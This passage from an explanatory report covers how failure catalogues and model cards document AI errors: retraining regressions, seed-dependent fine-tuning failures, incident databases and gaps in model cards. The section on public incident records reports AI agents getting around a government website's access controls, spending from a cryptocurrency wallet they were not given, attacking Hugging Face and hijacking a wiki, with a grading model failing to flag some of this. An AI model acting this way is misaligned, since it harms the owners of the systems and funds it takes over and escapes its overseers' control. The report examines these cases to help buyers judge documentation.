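| Total | 4,825 | 175 | 5,000 |

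The update fixed 110 misses and introduced 60. This can happen because retraining adjusts parameters that the model uses for every image. The team should look at the 60 newly missed images, and if 25 of them show people carrying boxes, it has a new candidate failure class.

A saved test becomes less reliable with use. Engineers who see results on the same 260 images after every change will tune the model to them, perhaps without meaning to. The team therefore needs new images before it closes an entry. Suppose the latest version misses 5 of the 260 saved images, or 2%, but 12 of 300 new ones, or 4%. The confidence interval for the new images runs from 2.3% to 6.9%. If the developer's limit is 8%, the team can close the entry. With four misses in only 100 new images, the interval would reach 9.8%, and the entry should stay open. The team should keep running the test after closing the entry,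 because a later update may bring the failure back.

### Changes in inputs and reports from users

A model's error rate can also rise without an update when its inputs change. A warehouse may add a night shift or issue darker jackets. Software can track some of these changes without anyone labelling images, for example by recording each image's brightness. If the share of dark images rises from 3% to 12%, the camera will miss more people even though its miss rate at each light level stays the same.

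Automatic tracking only covers properties that somebody thought to record, so people should also label a random sample of recent images. If the camera misses 22 people in a monthly sample of 500, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 2.9% to 6.6%. A sample of this size would almost certainly reveal a doubling of the usual 4.5% miss rate, but could easily fail to show a rise to 6%. Combining several months would make a small rise easier to detect.

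The team should match each user report to an existing entry or record it as a new candidate. The camera still misses about 4% of kneeling workers, so one report of a miss is not enough to reopen the closed entry, but several from one site in a week should prompt a new test. The team should also record when each error happened and when it discovered the error. A long gap between the two dates is a sign of poor monitoring.

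### Why two training runs can fail differently

Retraining a model can change its failure rate even when the developer makes no deliberate changes. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of new parameters. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses "recipe" for everything else that affects the result, including the base model, the data, the training procedure and the software. The paper studies fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further for a particular task. Some companies repeat fine-tuning for every customer or whenever new data arrives.

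The researchers trained models to detect made-up answers to questions. They combined nine base models with four amounts of training data to get 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs. They scored each run by averaging its accuracy on made-up answers and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing would score 50%. They counted a run as a failure if it scored below 70%.

With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several scoring little better than guessing. The average was 88%, a score almost no run got. Of the 27 recipes that averaged at least 70%, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Such a failure can go unnoticed, because a detector that has stopped working may flag nothing, and its users may conclude there were no made-up answers.

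Choi and colleagues propose adding a "recipe card" to the model card. The developer would state the lowest acceptable score, the number of runs, including discarded ones, and how many failed. It would also give an upper limit on the probability that a run fails. If none of N runs failed, the limit at 90% confidence is

1 − 0.1^(1/N)

This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%. After five runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 37%, and it takes 22 such runs to bring that limit below 10%. The table applies the method to three of the recipes, with a tolerance of one failed run in ten.

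| Base model and training examples | Failed runs | Upper limit | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 500 | 0 of 59 | 3.8% | Yes |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 500 | 3 of 59 | 11.0% | Not established |
| RoBERTa-large, 2,000 | 12 of 59 | 28.6% | Not established |

Only nine of the 36 recipes met the tolerance. To check the method, the researchers repeatedly judged each recipe on 29 of its runs and counted failures among the other 30. When they approved recipes by their average score, 48% of cases had failures in more than a tenth of the other runs, compared with 0.6% when they used the upper limit.

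The BERT-base procedure that never failed in 59 runs failed in 20 of 29 when the researchers used it to retrain the model on dialogues, and in 5 of 29 on summaries. A customer that retrains a model on its own data therefore needs its own failure count.

The method requires little computing for small models. Fifty-nine runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the largest model. Training a leading language model from scratch 59 times would be impractical, and the experiments do not show how much such models would vary.

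A limit on overall accuracy can also hide a failure class. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which training runs with similar accuracy made their errors on different demographic groups, and suggest setting a limit for each group. If the forklift camera's developer retrains the model for each customer, the developer could count how many of the retrained models miss more than 8% of kneeling workers.

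### What public incident records add

Outsiders cannot see a company's internal tests, but they can search public records of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects press reports, so it can contain failures that a developer left out of its own documents. It will rarely contain failures that reporters did not find interesting or that nobody noticed, such as a gun that a camera missed.

The usefulness of news reporting for a catalogue depends on what the reporters knew. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives false positive rates by group for the British police database and states that they apply at a lower setting, so a reader can derive a failure class from it. A full entry would still need the exact threshold and the number of searches tested. The article also appeared more than a year after police chiefs learned of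 the bias. The reports on the crisp bag give no error rate because they describe a single event.

OpenAI set up its own public list of incidents after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in July 2026. In September it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 the list had 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four cases added most recently all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

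In one of the four cases, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. A second model, which graded the agent's work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another, on June 26, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

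A reader can derive a candidate failure class from these two cases, which is tasks where an agent meets an access restriction or finds someone else's credentials. The rate is unknown because calculating it would require knowing how often agents met such a restriction and stopped. It is also unclear which products are affected, since the wallet case involved the GPT-5.6 Sol family but the agent that took the hospital data was an unnamed internal model. A customer could still set up a mock website with a locked page and count how often its own agent tries to get in.

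OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. The block prevents a repeat in those settings but does not show that the agents would now respect a restriction. Many customers' agents have internet access, so a catalogue entry for this failure should stay open until new tests show the behaviour has changed.

Outsiders also cannot measure how incomplete the list is. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared, and that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

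The second part of that defence is only partly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed a European code of practice with deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But companies send these reports to the authorities, so a buyer would not see them.

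Even a catalogue that draws on several companies is skewed towards those that publish more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, includes 24 incidents that METR found in public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts are not evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes the incidents harder to interpret.

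*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes three kinds of information that help identify an incident's cause: the tools the agent used, its written reasoning, and how its developer trained it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made system changes that left it unusable. A log of the agent's commands would help a tester reproduce the error and find which requests trigger it.

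### How good published documentation is

Incident records are patchy, so buyers rely mostly on what developers publish about their own models. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. They found that developers had filled in the training section much more consistently than the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact, as Choi and colleagues recount.

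*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025), a smaller study of 100 Hugging Face model cards, found a similar pattern. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation measures, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. The cards were also hard to compare because information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

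The researchers then scored 50 models, including those of the leading companies. For each topic, software searched for public documents, and three language models classified the information by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most others scored below 60%. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points for information on deceptive behaviour and 124 of 200 for information on made-up answers.

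These scores measure whether a developer has written about a topic, not whether what it wrote is true. The topics also don't include performance in particular operating conditions, so the developer of an image model could get full marks without testing it in the dark. The paper also needs checking, because its text gives 23 topics but its table lists 36.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers models that anyone can download and modify. The researchers searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face in January 2026 for words related to safety. They found that 498 models had a card and 376 had sections specifically about safety, but only 183 cards contained any of the search terms for harmful bias.

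A keyword search cannot distinguish a measured error rate from a disclaimer, and the researchers found many disclaimers. A typical one warned that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures observed or the conditions that made them worse. A keyword search can also miss a useful warning if it is worded unexpectedly, such as "misses people at night".

Even unusually thorough model cards leave out basic facts. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 long cards for popular models and sorted their contents under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Forty-four cards had no results for combinations of factors, such as age and sex, and 45 gave no decision threshold. Some of these models generate text or images and have no threshold to report, but this does not explain the missing results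 for combinations of factors.

### Why limitations are missing and whether readers use them

Mamirov and colleagues suggest that the gaps exist because thorough documentation takes staff time, published details may help competitors, the necessary knowledge is spread across separate teams, and nobody holds developers to account for omissions. These arguments are plausible, but they are not based on interviews with developers.

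The cards provide some evidence that the effort of reporting affects what developers include. In a random sample of 198 cards, Choi and colleagues found that 56% included a fixed training seed, which few readers need, but only three included results from more than one training run. Training software fills in the seed automatically, and half the cards used its template. If the template also had a field for failed runs, more developers might report them. Secrecy may explain other omissions, since a developer gains little by publishing unfavourable results.

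User demand seems to have little effect on how much safety language model cards contain. Chae and colleagues found that the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta's and Google's cards tending to have more of these words than the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

There is less evidence on whether readers act on what they learn. In the experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people used a model better when they knew where it was weak, but the researchers gave them this information during the task, whereas a buyer has to find the document first. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which interactive model cards improved people's understanding of a model's behaviour, but this does not show that they made better decisions. British police chiefs did act on the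 warning about their face searches, but gave way to their forces a month later. Better documents alone may therefore change little when the reader benefits from ignoring them.

### Cards drafted by language models

If effort is part of the problem, a language model could help by writing the first draft. Toma and colleagues had one write cards for the same 48 models, using the models' papers and other files. Two more language models checked each section against the files, and a third settled disagreements. These checks rated 26 of the 48 drafts entirely correct. The others typically had one incorrect section, with errors such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% of the errors were claims that nothing in the files supported. These counts are approximate because the checkers were language models.

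The drafts were weakest in the sections a failure catalogue needs most. The section on caveats was empty in 12 of the 48 drafts, compared with three of the original cards. The larger *MetaGAI* study found similar gaps. The best of ten language models left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards, and on average the models filled in fewer than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance. Giving a model more source documents barely helped.

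Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they cannot supply a miss rate that nobody has measured. They are more useful for turning a table of test results into readable entries, provided somebody checks every number and condition in the draft against the table.

### Checks for judging a catalogue

A buyer can learn a good deal about a catalogue in an afternoon by asking these questions:

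- Does each entry give an error rate and a sample size? Many popular cards only warn that a model "may generate harmful content".
- Did the developer test the version on sale, and did it look for new errors as well as fixed ones? In the forklift example, an update that removed 50 misses overall also introduced 60.
- If the developer retrains the model for each customer, how many training runs did it test, and how many failed? An average of 88% concealed 12 failures in 59 runs.
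- Does the entry state the threshold and give results for relevant combinations of factors? Most of the 48 long cards did neither.
- Did the developer close entries on the basis of new data? A model can do well on saved images because engineers have tuned it to them.
- When did each failure happen, and when did the developer find out? OpenAI took until September to discover a payment made in June.
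- Does the catalogue include failures of this product that the press has reported? OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published it.
- If a language model drafted the entries, who checked them against the test results? Of 48 drafted cards, 22 contained at least one error.
- Does the developer say how it found the failures and what the list probably leaves out? Without that, a short list could mean a good model or a lazy search.
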